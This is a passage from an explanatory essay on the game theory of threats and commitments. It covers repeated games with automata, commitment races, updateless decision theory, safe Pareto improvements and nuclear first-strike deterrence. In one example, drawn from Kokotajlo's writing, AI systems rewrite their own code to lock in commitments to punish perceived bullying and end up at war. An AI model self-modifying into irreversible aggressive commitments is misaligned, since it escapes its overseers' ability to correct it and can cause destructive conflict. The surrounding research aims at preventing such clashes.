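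Strong won't have unlimited computing power in practice, so it matters how large an advantage it needs. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studies repeated zero-sum games in which both players use automata and one player's can be larger. Each player chooses its automaton in secret and may choose at random. Ben-Porath proves that if the smaller automaton has *n* states and the larger has *n*², or any other fixed power of *n*, the size advantage vanishes as *n* grows. The average payoffs approach those of a single round between two players who randomise optimally.

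The smaller player can defend itself without responding to its opponent. It draws a random sequence of *n* moves, using the probabilities that would be optimal in a single round, and builds an automaton that repeats this sequence forever. Until the sequence repeats, past moves don't help predict the next one. To exploit the repetition, the larger automaton has to recognise which sequence it is facing, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with *n*.

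Ben-Porath also shows that an automaton can exploit every *n*-state opponent if its number of states is *n* times the number of different *n*-state automata. It doesn't always need this many. The automaton identifies its opponent from the opponent's moves, then switches to a part of itself designed to beat that opponent. But even with only two actions for each player, there are more than 10²³ different ten-state automata.

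Ben-Porath finds that in two-player games that aren't zero-sum, a size advantage that grows more slowly than exponentially doesn't change the range of possible equilibrium payoffs. As the automata grow, this range approaches the full set of average payoffs that give each player at least its minimax value. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* obtains a similar result for games with a known number of rounds. So a smaller machine can still do as well in equilibrium as Weak could with a readable program, but it can also do as badly.

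More computing power can still decide the winner in other contests. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, model players whose payoffs shrink the longer they compute, and find equilibria in which the player with much more computing power wins.

### When Strong can't see the commitment

If Strong can predict Weak completely, it also knows how firmly Weak is committed. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, examines the opposite case, in which one party offers another a contract and only the party offering it knows how tempted it will be to break the contract.

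In Li's example, a borrower offers an interest rate, and an investor then decides how much to invest. If the borrower doesn't repay, a court gives the investor everything the borrower owns. A borrower with more property has more to lose by defaulting, and so has more power to commit.

Suppose the borrower's property is worth either 0.75 or 0.24. If the investor knows it is worth 0.75, the borrower offers a rate of 0.5, receives an investment of 0.5 and gains 0.25. If the property is worth only 0.24, the borrower can credibly promise a rate of at most 0.2, so it receives an investment of 0.2 and gains 0.16.

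Now suppose only the borrower knows what its property is worth. If the investor treated an offer of 0.5 as proof of wealth, the poorer borrower would make the same offer, default and gain 0.76. So the investor can't tell the two types of borrower apart by their offers.

Both borrowers could offer the same high rate, with the richer one repaying and the poorer one defaulting. The investor would then invest less than if he were sure of repayment. Li rules this out with a standard condition, the Intuitive Criterion, under which the investor doesn't attribute an unexpected offer to someone who could only lose by making it. Suppose the richer borrower offers a lower rate, chosen so that even an investor who was sure of repayment would invest slightly less than before. A borrower that intends to default could only lose by offering this rate, because it would receive a smaller investment and save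 no interest. The investor should therefore conclude that the borrower will repay, and invest almost as much as before. The richer borrower saves more in interest than it loses in investment, so it switches to the lower rate and the arrangement breaks down.

Li proves that in every equilibrium that satisfies this condition, each type earns only what the least committed type would earn if the other side knew its type. Here, both borrowers gain 0.16, however unlikely the borrower is to be poor. Information about the borrower therefore helps only if it rules out the poorest type. For example, if a credit rating sorts borrowers into bands, each borrower gets the terms that suit the poorest borrower in its band.

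The result applies to a single contract, and Li notes that earlier studies of repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion. The result also concerns promises to pay, and its argument depends on the interest rate mattering only to a borrower that intends to repay. Weak has no term like the interest rate to adjust when it threatens Strong.

In the example game, the value of a hidden device depends on how likely Strong thinks it is that Weak has one. If Strong thinks the chance is above one half, it shares, and Weak gets 4 with or without a device. If Strong thinks the chance is below one half, it takes. A Weak with a device then resists and gets 0, while a Weak without one complies and gets 1. Announcing the device doesn't help, because a Weak without one would make the same announcement.

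A player who commits first can lose the entire benefit of doing so if the other player sees the commitment with even slight errors, as Kyle Bagwell showed in a 1995 paper that Li cites. For example, suppose installing a device lowers Weak's payoff by 0.1 and Strong's inspection gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If Strong were certain that Weak had installed the device, it would dismiss a negative result as an error and share anyway. But then Weak could gain 0.1 by not installing it, so there is no equilibrium in which Strong is certain that Weak installed it.

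Weak can keep most of its leverage by installing the device only some of the time. In one equilibrium, Weak installs it with probability 0.9, and Strong always shares after a positive inspection and about 96% of the time after a negative one. Weak then averages 3.88 after paying for the device, compared with 3.9 if Strong's inspections were always accurate.

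## Which side commits first

Once Weak's device exists, Strong can predict what it will do, and Strong does best to share, just as the better predictor in Slepnev's number game has to settle for a dollar. But Strong may also predict whether Weak would build the device, which can depend on how Weak expects Strong to respond. If Strong binds itself to bear whatever Weak threatens rather than share, and Weak foresees this, Weak has no reason to build the device.

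### The game of commitments

Suppose each player makes one choice before the example game begins. Weak either builds its usual device, which complies after a Share and resists after a Take, or doesn't. Strong either stays responsive, meaning that it will best-respond to whatever Weak has built, or binds itself to ignore threats and take regardless. Strong's payoff comes first, as before:

| | Strong stays responsive | Strong ignores threats |
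|---|---|---|
| Weak threatens | 6, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Weak doesn't threaten | 9, 1 | 9, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for Weak to threaten and Strong to stay responsive, because Weak would drop from 4 to 1 by switching alone, and Strong from 6 to 3. It is also an equilibrium for Strong to ignore threats and Weak to make none, because Weak would drop from 1 to 0 by threatening, and Strong already has the highest payoff in the game.

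Strong can deter threats without always ignoring them. If it ignores them with probability *s*, Weak gets 4(1 − *s*) on average by threatening and 1 by not threatening. Weak therefore does better by not threatening if *s* is above 3/4, and is indifferent at exactly 3/4.

The threshold depends on how much a Take leaves Weak with. If that were 0.1 instead of 1, Weak would do better to threaten as long as *s* was below 97.5%. So the more Strong takes, the harder it is to deter Weak from threatening.

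The equilibrium at (9, 1) is less robust than the one at (6, 4). Suppose Strong thinks that Weak will threaten with some small probability *t*, whatever Strong does. Strong then averages 9 − 3*t* by staying responsive and 9 − 6*t* by ignoring threats, so ignoring them is worse. Ignoring threats benefits Strong only if it changes Weak's decision, so Weak must see or predict this policy before building the device. The equilibrium at (6, 4) holds under much more doubt, because Weak still threatens even if it thinks Strong is more likely than not to ignore the threat.

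Strong also needs a commitment device. Once Weak's threat is in place, Strong would rather share and get 6 than take and get 3, so it needs a penalty of more than 3 to stop itself from sharing. Weak needs a penalty of only slightly more than 1 to make itself resist.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case like this in 1984. Two people share a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One of them always carries out his threats, even at his own expense, and he enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since the bomber then has nothing to gain by making them.

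Then the bomber briefly forgets this and repeats his old threat to get a coconut. The slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the slave to acquire this disposition, but still irrational to refuse the coconut. The bomber has Weak's role here, because he makes the threats, and the explosion corresponds to (3, 0). Binding oneself to ignore threats is worthwhile only if the other side knows about it and remembers it.

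### Commitment races

The two equilibria give each side a reason to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo named this situation in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019).

He mainly discusses what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. A responsive Strong is a coward in this sense, and Weak's device exploits that.

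A party commits first, in the sense that matters here, if the other side learns of its commitment while still free to choose. Kokotajlo stresses that this order doesn't depend on clock time. A side can learn of a commitment by predicting it as well as by observing it. Suppose Weak can build its device on Monday, and Strong will bind itself on Friday to take. If Weak can already predict this on Monday, its best response is not to build the device, so Strong wins the race although it acts four days later.

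Thinking less can therefore be an advantage. If Weak thinks hard about Strong, it may work out that Strong will ignore threats, and it will then back down if it best-responds. If Weak builds the device before working this out, a Strong that foresees the device has to choose between 6 and 3. In the discussion of his post, Kokotajlo described someone who knows nothing and commits to a plan that benefits himself, with war as the alternative. A better-informed coward who foresees this commitment will go along with the plan.

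Strong has the same reason to commit early. If it thinks much about Weak first, it may discover that Weak is already committed.

A party can also refuse to learn what the other side has committed to. In Chicken, throwing out the steering wheel achieves nothing if the other driver is wearing a blindfold, so if both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to do it. One reader of the post concluded that commitment matters less than Kokotajlo thinks, because the other side can always cut off communication. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is like making a commitment. The driver commits to acting on what he already believes, hoping the other will see the blindfold and swerve, but both drivers may try this.

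### How both sides can lose

Two parties can easily bind themselves without knowing about each other and end up at (3, 0), even if neither is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying slightly differently, because one judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

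The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. In the example game, suppose that the payoffs without an agreement are (3, 0) and that Strong can agree to share only some of the time. Strong can then gain at most 6 and Weak at most 4.

| Standard of fairness | Strong | Weak |
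|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7.2 | 2.8 |

If Weak resists whenever it gets less than 3.5 and Strong has bound itself never to give more than 2.8, they lose most of what they were dividing because their commitments are 0.7 apart.

Kokotajlo argues that the race to commit first gives even intelligent agents a reason to commit before they are wise enough to foresee the problem and choose better commitments. Everyone would benefit if everyone waited and learned more, but each party can gain by committing a little earlier than the others.

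Weak could try to protect itself by adding exceptions to its commitment, such as "resist after a Take, unless Strong turns out to have had a good reason". A reader suggested something similar, and Kokotajlo replied that this does little to solve the problem. Thinking of all the right exceptions takes a long time, and meanwhile a coward may realise that a certain kind of opponent will threaten it regardless, and add an exception for that opponent.

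People seldom ruin each other in this way, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might do so more often. A program can make a lifelong commitment on a whim by changing its own code, which no human can do. Its commitments may be more credible, and it may be harder to retaliate against. It may also care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many others as powerful as itself. He says he isn't certain that the problem is big, and he doesn't expect terrible outcomes by default.

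### Refusing just often enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who invented a precursor of updateless decision theory, thinks that only foolish agents get into commitment races. In an objection to Kokotajlo's post, he argued that an able agent wouldn't give in to an opponent just because the opponent had committed first. He was especially suspicious of any argument that ends with the computationally weaker agent winning.

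His alternative is to refuse unfair offers with a carefully chosen probability. Suppose two people can divide $10 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. The first demands $6, and the second thinks $5 is fair. The second should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first then averages slightly less than $5, so he gains nothing by demanding $6, however early he committed to it.

Weak can use this rule if it thinks (6, 4) is fair. It should then resist a Take with a probability just over 1/2, so that Strong gets less on average from taking than from sharing. At exactly 1/2, Strong would get the same average payoff from both, and might take out of spite or by mistake.

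If this threat fails to deter Strong, it wastes less than certain resistance would. Strong then averages almost 6 instead of 3, and Weak averages almost 0.5 instead of 0.

The rule develops an idea from an earlier post by Yudkowsky, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. A player may accept less than it considers fair, but only if the other player also ends up with less than its fair payoff. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation gives each player 12 and constant defection gives each 8. A player who thinks (12, 12) is fair should refuse (11, 13), because accepting it would reward the opponent for having a self-serving idea of fairness. But the player can accept (10, 11), where the opponent gets less than 12. Both still do better than under constant defection. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised the idea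 by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

The rule must also account for Strong's other opportunities, as Yudkowsky points out for trade in general. If Strong can walk away after meeting resistance and try the same thing on someone else, resisting half the time may not lower Strong's final payoff enough.

### When both sides use the rule

Yudkowsky assumes that each player already has some standard of fairness, and his rule covers only how to apply it. So Strong can use the rule too. If it thinks that (9, 1) is fair, it will see Weak's device as an attempt to extort 3 units. Weak averages less than 1 from the usual device if Strong ignores it with a probability just above the 3/4 threshold from the game of commitments.

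Suppose both players use the rule against each other. Weak resists a Take about half the time. This threat is less risky for Weak than certain resistance, so Strong has to ignore it more often, about 6/7 of the time, to make the threat unprofitable. The average payoffs are then about 6 for Strong and 1 for Weak. Each player gets what the other considers fair for it, and together they waste 3 units.

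Both players do much better than at (3, 0), but Weak has no leverage left, since it gets the same 1 it would have got without a threat. Weak's rule stops Strong from profiting by taking, but it can't make Strong share Weak's view of what is fair.

Martín Soto, who has studied how updateless agents bargain, raised a more general objection in his exchange with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's rule shapes the incentives of an opponent who will best-respond to it. But the opponent could instead look at the rule and punish any player whose idea of fairness is too far from its own, and a player that best-responds to that threat would change its idea of fairness. Soto sees no neutral reason to expect one side to adapt rather than the other.

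Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about agents that deserve to be called rational. He uses "consequentialist" in a narrow sense that excludes an agent that refuses unfair offers at its own expense. He worries that people will build AI systems that are consequentialists in this sense, because most accounts of rational choice that experts would offer tell an agent to best-respond to its opponents. A system might also start out this way and get caught in a race to commit before it could improve itself.

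Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory. He suggested that perhaps every agent should just try to win the race to commit first as cleverly as it can.

Kokotajlo pointed out that aggressive commitments work only if most opponents give in. Against opponents that resist exploitation, they lead to damaging fights, and perhaps to everyone else joining forces against the aggressor. He expected AI systems to handle these situations better than humans do. Dai doubted this, because humans often give in to threats, and an AI system that learned from them or deferred to them might do the same.

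### Does better prediction favour the stronger side?

Another reader of Kokotajlo's post argued that knowledge, rather than timing, decides the race to commit. Every commitment gives up some freedom to adapt later, so committing is risky for a party that can't foresee the consequences. A better predictor can choose commitments it is less likely to regret. This reader therefore expected more powerful agents to beat weaker ones most of the time.

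The game of commitments gives some support to this view. Suppose Weak will threaten unless it notices that Strong has bound itself to ignore threats, and it notices this with probability *n*. If Strong always binds itself, it gets 9 when Weak notices and 3 when Weak doesn't, an average of 3 + 6*n*. If Strong never binds itself, it gets 6. Strong therefore does better by always binding itself only if *n* is above 1/2.

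If Strong can predict which opponents will notice, it binds itself against those and stays responsive towards the rest. It then never meets resistance and averages 6 + 3*n*. When *n* is 1/2, prediction raises its average from 6 to 7.5. All of this gain comes from the opponents that notice, who get 1 while the oblivious ones get 4.

Weak would therefore prefer not to know what Strong has committed to, and to have Strong know this. This is the race to avoid learning things again, and Kokotajlo thinks that knowing more doesn't necessarily bring more power in it. A better predictor has an advantage over an opponent that can be influenced by what it learns, but not over one that has visibly cut itself off from learning. If Weak cuts itself off, it gives up the chance to back down when Strong really has committed, so it needs to be fairly confident that Strong hasn't.

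### Updatelessness

Updateless decision theory seems to remove the need to hurry to commit. A standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he pays an agent $1,000, provided he predicts that the agent would have paid him $100 after heads. The coin lands heads, and he asks for the $100.

Paying now gains the agent nothing. But before the toss, it would have wanted to commit to paying, because that commitment is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent pays even if it never made the commitment, because it follows the policy that had the highest expected value under its prior, the beliefs it started with.

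An updateless Weak could therefore do without a commitment device. If Strong takes, Weak asks what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, and does that. It can work out the details then and still get the benefit of an early commitment, as long as Strong can predict that it reasons this way. Some people hope that superintelligent AI systems will avoid commitment races by being updateless.

Soto argued against this hope in 2024. An updateless agent has to decide, based on its prior, which later discoveries can affect its actions. If it lets its actions depend on what it learns about its opponent, it can avoid a clash, but the opponent can exploit this by committing to something aggressive. Ignoring what it learns prevents this exploitation but leaves the agent stuck with any mistaken beliefs it started with.

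The agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. That decision would depend on everything it had learned, so an opponent could exploit it in the same way. Reasoning about the opponent raises the same problem as observing it, because a few minutes of game theory may reveal what the opponent is likely to do.

Two updateless players with different priors can therefore still end up at (3, 0). If Weak's prior gives a 50% chance that Strong will ignore threats, threatening is worth 2 to Weak on average, compared with 1 for not threatening. If Strong's prior gives a 60% chance that Weak will notice Strong's binding and back down, binding is worth 6.6 to Strong on average, compared with 6 for staying responsive. Each player follows the best policy under its own prior, so Strong binds itself and Weak resists.

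Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can always respond to what it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed but said the problem remains, because the earlier self still has to choose how the agent should respond, and it may choose badly. No rule for making this choice works for every prior.

One suggested compromise is for an agent to be updateless about observations, such as how a coin landed, but always to take account of the results of its own calculations. Such an agent would have no reason to avoid thinking. Soto replies that this might work if every agent did it, but that some could expect to gain by committing before they finished calculating.

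Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help either. Soto points out that as a machine gets smarter, it gets better at beating humans at Go but no better at beating a copy of itself. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, and also better ways to get a little more than their share. This doesn't make races to commit first inevitable, since most strategic thinking may turn out to be safe, and agents may discover this before they act rashly. But being updateless doesn't guarantee that they will avoid a race.

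### Delayed commitments

Clashes would matter less if the players could withdraw incompatible commitments. Strong could commit to take unless it later found that Weak had already committed to resist, which would in effect make it a responsive Strong. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) explains that a party might reject such a clause because an opponent that knows the party will withdraw its commitment in a clash can demand more.

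One proposed protocol avoids this problem by delaying when commitments become binding. The parties commit through a shared system, such as the Ethereum network or an international body, which records the time of each commitment. Each commitment becomes binding after a fixed period, and its maker can withdraw it before then. The party that committed later may make its decision about withdrawing depend on the earlier party's decision, but the earlier party may not make its own depend on the later party's.

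Suppose the period is one minute. Weak registers its threat one second after the start. One second later, Strong, which hasn't yet seen the threat, binds itself to take. Without a delay, the payoffs would be (3, 0). With the delay, Strong can decide to withdraw if Weak's threat stands. Weak lets its threat stand, so Strong shares and the payoffs are (6, 4).

The parties submit these decisions in encoded form and reveal them only after the deadline. Otherwise, each would race to show that its decision was final. For the same reason, anyone who learns of a decision early can cancel the commitment.

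The protocol reduces the risk of disaster, but it preserves Weak's leverage only if Weak registers first. If Strong registers a second earlier, Weak is the one that can safely withdraw, and the payoffs are (9, 1). The delay gives both sides time to notice a clash, but the faster party still has the advantage at the start.

Strong could also register second and refuse to withdraw, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol works only if Strong can't bind itself just as easily outside it. If Strong already expects to win commitment races, it has little reason to join, so the parties would need to adopt the system before they know which of them it will favour.

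### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to make clashes between the players less destructive, since they may not be avoidable. One way to try this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the players bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022, and it is the subject of DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems.

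For example, two parties might bargain as they otherwise would, but agree that if they fail, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent. The parties can do this without agreeing on what is fair, as long as they agree that some other outcome would be better for both than fighting.

They can do this with what DiGiovanni calls renegotiation programs. Such a program follows its original strategy against any opponent that doesn't use one. Against an opponent that does, it makes the same demands as its original strategy would. If these lead to conflict, it proposes a less harmful outcome and accepts it if the other program proposes the same one.

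The players may still disagree about which outcome to substitute, which brings back the original bargaining problem on a smaller scale. According to DiGiovanni, a 2024 paper he wrote with colleagues gives conditions under which the players can overcome this by each offering a set of acceptable outcomes. Neither player then ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands.

In the example game, Strong would get 6 by conceding to Weak's threat, and Weak would get 1 by conceding to Strong. So the players would replace (3, 0) with at least (6, 1). They could do this with a lottery in which Weak resists 3/7 of the time. These are the same payoffs as when both players use Yudkowsky's rule, because in both cases a player that insists on its own terms gets about as much as it would by giving in.

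### What happens to Weak's leverage

If Strong was going to ignore the threat anyway, replacing (3, 0) with (6, 1) helps both players. But Strong now gets 6 whether or not it shares, so the threat no longer gives it a reason to share. If this leads Strong to refuse when it would otherwise have shared, Weak's payoff falls from 4 to 1.

DiGiovanni therefore expects parties to join only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. He considers two ways to make this precise. One is participation independence, which requires a party to make the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't joined. For example, if Strong would have shared with a Weak that had no renegotiation program, it must also share with a Weak that has one.

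This may not be enough to protect Weak. Suppose Strong long ago bound itself to take, because it expected most opponents to use renegotiation programs and so expected clashes to do little harm. It now takes whether or not Weak has such a program, so it satisfies participation independence. But if Strong had expected real conflict, it would have stayed responsive and Weak would have got 4.

A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, rules this out. It requires Strong to make the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that Weak wouldn't join. DiGiovanni finds the general argument for this condition less clear, although some researchers consider it important. In this game, Weak keeps its leverage because of this condition.

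Weak must also be able to check that Strong meets the condition. The 2024 results assume that each party can verify exactly how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. That is reasonable between programs that read each other, but if Weak can't read Strong, it would have to trust what Strong says about its commitment. The results also assume that the parties commit independently of each other, and DiGiovanni lists the case where one party moves first as a question for further work.

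Surrogate goals may be easier to check. Strong could have an agent bargain for it that cares about something Strong considers worthless, such as keeping a certain painting from burning. Weak can then threaten to burn the painting instead of destroying 7 units. If the agent is as likely to give in to this threat as to the original one, Weak keeps its leverage, and neither side loses anything it really values if Weak carries out the threat. Burning the painting must also be slightly better for Weak than resisting, so that Weak prefers the new threat. Weak might only need to verify the agent's goals to trust the arrangement, though DiGiovanni treats this as an open question.

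The order of decisions matters here too. If Strong first creates the agent and lets it decide how to respond to threats, the decision is made by an agent that wants to save the painting. If Strong decides to ignore threats before creating the agent, it does so knowing that it can lose only a painting it doesn't care about.

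## When the stronger party can strike before the threat is carried out

Weak can lose its leverage even if it committed first and Strong has read its whole commitment. In a program game, both programs always run, so Strong can submit a program that takes, but not one that deletes Weak's program before it resists. In practice, Strong may be able to smash Weak's commitment device, cut it off from whatever it controls, or kill the people who operate it. Without the device, Weak complies because it prefers a payoff of 1 to 0.

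### Attacking the device

Suppose Strong has a third option in the example game, which is to attack the device and then take. The attack lowers Strong's payoff by *c* and destroys the device with probability *q*. If it succeeds, Weak complies and Strong gets 9 − *c*. If it fails, the device resists and Strong gets 3 − *c*. Strong's average payoff from attacking is therefore 3 + 6*q* − *c*. Sharing gives it 6, so Weak's threat holds only while:

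*q* ≤ (3 + *c*)/6

If launching the attack doesn't reduce Strong's payoff, the device has to survive at least half of the time to deter it. If launching it reduces Strong's payoff by 1, Strong needs more than a two-thirds chance of success for the attack to be worthwhile. At a reduction of 3 or more, the attack is never worthwhile, because Strong gains only 3 by getting rid of the device.

| Chance of success *q* | Strong's payoff from a free attack | Strong's payoff if the attack costs 1 |
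|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 7.8 | 6.8 |

When Strong attacks, Weak gets 1 if it loses the device and 0 if the device survives and resists. A device that provokes an attack therefore leaves Weak worse off than it would be without one, even if the attack does no other damage.

These figures assume that the device responds to a failed attack as it would to a Take. If it ignored failed attacks, Strong could attack, take if the attack worked, and share if it didn't. That would give Strong 6 + 3*q* − *c* on average, which is better than sharing without attacking at any chance of success if *c* is 0, and when *q* is above one third if *c* is 1. Weak's rule therefore has to cover attacks on the device as well as Takes.

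The device may also fail on its own. If it carries out the threat only with probability *p* even when nobody has damaged it, a free attack followed by a Take meets resistance with probability *p*(1 − *q*). Strong shares if:

*p*(1 − *q*) ≥ 1/2

A device that works 80% of the time therefore deters Strong only if *q* is at most 37.5%. One that works half the time deters Strong only if Strong has no chance of destroying it.

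As with misreading, a more harmful threat can fail more often and still deter. If resistance harmed Strong by 9 units instead of 6, a fully reliable device would deter a free attack if *q* was at most two thirds.

### What is left after the first strike

American strategists worked on this problem in the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each threaten the other with nuclear weapons but neither could be sure its own would survive a surprise attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, then at the RAND Corporation, argued that counting bombers and rockets was a poor way to measure deterrence, because one outdated bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy many jets and missiles on the ground. To deter an attack, he argued, a country needs "a capability to strike second" with the weapons that survive. As The Defense Post (2024) summarises his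 argument, the more exposed the American force was, the more tempted the Soviets would be to gamble on a first strike in a crisis.

A country can protect its weapons by hardening them, hiding them or spreading them out. Suppose Strong can destroy any one of Weak's devices 90% of the time, each attempt succeeds or fails independently, and one surviving device is enough to carry out the whole threat. If attacking doesn't lower Strong's payoff, a single device won't deter it. Strong would destroy all the devices 53% of the time if Weak had six and 48% of the time if Weak had seven, so Weak needs seven to deter the attack. If attacking lowers Strong's payoff by 1, four are enough.

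Spreading the devices out works only if their failures are independent. If all seven wait for an order from one command post, and Strong has a 90% chance of destroying that post, they deter Strong no better than one device would. More devices also make an accident more likely. If each has a 1% chance of going off by mistake, the chance that at least one of the seven does is almost 7%, which lowers Weak's average payoff by about 0.27.

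Schelling noticed that the possibility of surprise attack can reverse the usual view of disarmament. Suppose a country needs ten of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To reduce the expected number of survivors to ten, the attacker needs 20 missiles if the country has 20, 80 if it has 40, and 240 if it has 80. A treaty that limits each side to 20 missiles therefore makes a successful first strike possible, while a limit of 80 rules it out.

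### Automatic retaliation

Weak may also want its threat to survive the loss of the people who would order it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, the South Korean defence analyst Lee Sangkyu writes that if an American first strike knocked out the command system, Perimeter would launch a special missile to transmit the launch order to all surviving land- and submarine-based missiles. Lee calls this automatic, though outsiders can't be sure how much of the process runs without people.

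With such a system, killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation. The threat is also credible, because no survivor has to decide whether to carry it out.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes a variant that launches unless someone regularly sends a coded signal to stop it. An attacker who kills the sender or jams the signal therefore triggers the launch, but so does an ordinary fault in the transmitter. If the signal has a 1% chance of failing each month, the chance of a launch within a year is about 11%. Goldstein and Salib expect such systems to raise the risk of accidental launch substantially.

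False alarms add to the danger. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) mentions warnings that seagulls or meteors might look like aircraft or missiles on a radar screen.

### Fear of the other side's fear

Accidents also give Strong a reason to attack. If the device resists by mistake with probability *a* when Strong shares, sharing gives Strong only 6 − 3*a* on average. An attack that succeeds removes this risk as well as the threat, so Weak's threat now holds only while:

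*q* ≤ (3 + *c* − 3*a*)/6

With the seven devices above, the limit for a free attack falls from 50% to about 47%, just below Strong's 48% chance of destroying them all, so Weak needs an eighth device.

Trying to protect the device from attack can provoke one. Suppose an attack is free and would succeed 45% of the time, and the device never resists by mistake. Strong gets an average of 5.7 from attacking and 6 from sharing, so it shares. Weak still fears an attack, so it sets the device to react faster. This lowers Strong's chance of success to 42% but makes the device resist by mistake 20% of the time. Strong now gets 5.52 from attacking and 5.4 from sharing, so it attacks. Weak's average payoff falls from 4 to 0.42.

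In this example, Weak's fear of an attack gives Strong a reason to fear Weak. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how such fears can compound, with each side more likely to attack because it fears the other will attack out of fear. He asked whether this could happen to two players who calculate correctly and understand their situation, or only to players who panic.

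Strong would have done better here if Weak's device had been protected from attack in some other way, because Weak could then have left it on its slower setting. So a stronger party may want to help protect the weapons that threaten it. Schelling makes a similar point about nuclear rivals in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005, a reprint of a 1960 essay), arguing that a country can improve its own military position by working with its enemies on safeguards against surprise attack.

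### Letting someone else carry out the threat

Weak can also give the job of carrying out the threat to a deputy, an ally or an outside enforcer whom Strong can't easily reach. Suppose Strong can disable Weak's own device 90% of the time, and when it does, a third party resists on Weak's behalf with probability *s*. If Strong loses nothing by attacking the device, and attacks it and then takes, it will meet resistance with probability 0.1 + 0.9*s*. This is at least one half if *s* is at least 4/9, so even an unreliable third party can be enough.

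However, the third party will have its own interests. A deputy who takes over after Weak's leader dies may prefer surviving to carrying out the threat, and Strong may offer him good terms for doing nothing. The threat is also more likely to be carried out by mistake if more people are able to do it. If Weak tries to prevent this by restricting the third party, for example by requiring an order from the leader, Strong again has a single point to attack.

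### Showing the device and hiding it

Strong must know about a device to be deterred by it, but examining the device closely may make it easier for Strong to destroy. Program games avoid this conflict because reading a program doesn't give a player the power to damage it.

Suppose Strong believes with probability *b* that Weak has a working device, and thinks it could destroy that device with probability *q*. If an attack is free, Strong shares only if *b*(1 − *q*) is at least one half. Some illustrative numbers show what Weak can do:

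| What Strong can see | Belief *b* | Chance of destroying it *q* | *b*(1 − *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A device that works, but not its location | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| The device and its location | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Weak has leverage only in the middle case. Nuclear-armed submarines are an example, because a country can test its missiles in public and publish its policy while keeping the submarines' positions secret. Goldstein and Salib say the locations of American weapons are among the country's most closely guarded secrets.

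If Strong can simulate Weak, it could work out where Weak hid the device as easily as it could work out a password, unless Weak chose the hiding place at random in a way Strong can't predict. Even then, Strong might locate the device with sensors.

The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligent systems will locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure, because nuclear weapons aren't connected to a network that an attacker could break into directly, and the physics of sound in seawater limits how well even a very clever listener can track a submarine. They also think a country that felt threatened would harden its arsenal, give more people the authority to launch, or build an automatic launch system, all of which make accidents more likely.

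### North Korea's automatic clause

North Korea faces much stronger opponents and has had to choose between these remedies. South Korea has plans for precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and leadership. Kim Jong Un controls the nuclear forces personally, so an attack that killed him might disable the whole arsenal.

On 8 September 2022, North Korea adopted a law on nuclear policy that addresses this danger. Under its third article, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the nuclear command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance (translation quoted in 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, 2022).

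The clause requires only that an attack put the command system in danger, so it could take effect while Kim was still alive and in contact with his forces. Other parts of the law allow nuclear use even earlier, when North Korea judges that certain attacks are imminent, as the Japanese defence institute NIDS points out. An early trigger makes it harder to destroy the weapons before anyone can use them, but it also increases the risk of mistakes.

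The text doesn't make clear what "automatically" means. Writing for APLN, Lee thinks the clause describes something like Perimeter, and that North Korea will probably try to build such a system in the long run. Lee also thinks it may go too far to say that the clause delegates authority. 38 North's analysis gives more weight to another clause of the same article, which sets up a command organisation to help Kim decide to use nuclear weapons and carry out that decision. On this reading, people still carry out the order, but Kim prepared it in advance and they don't reconsider it.

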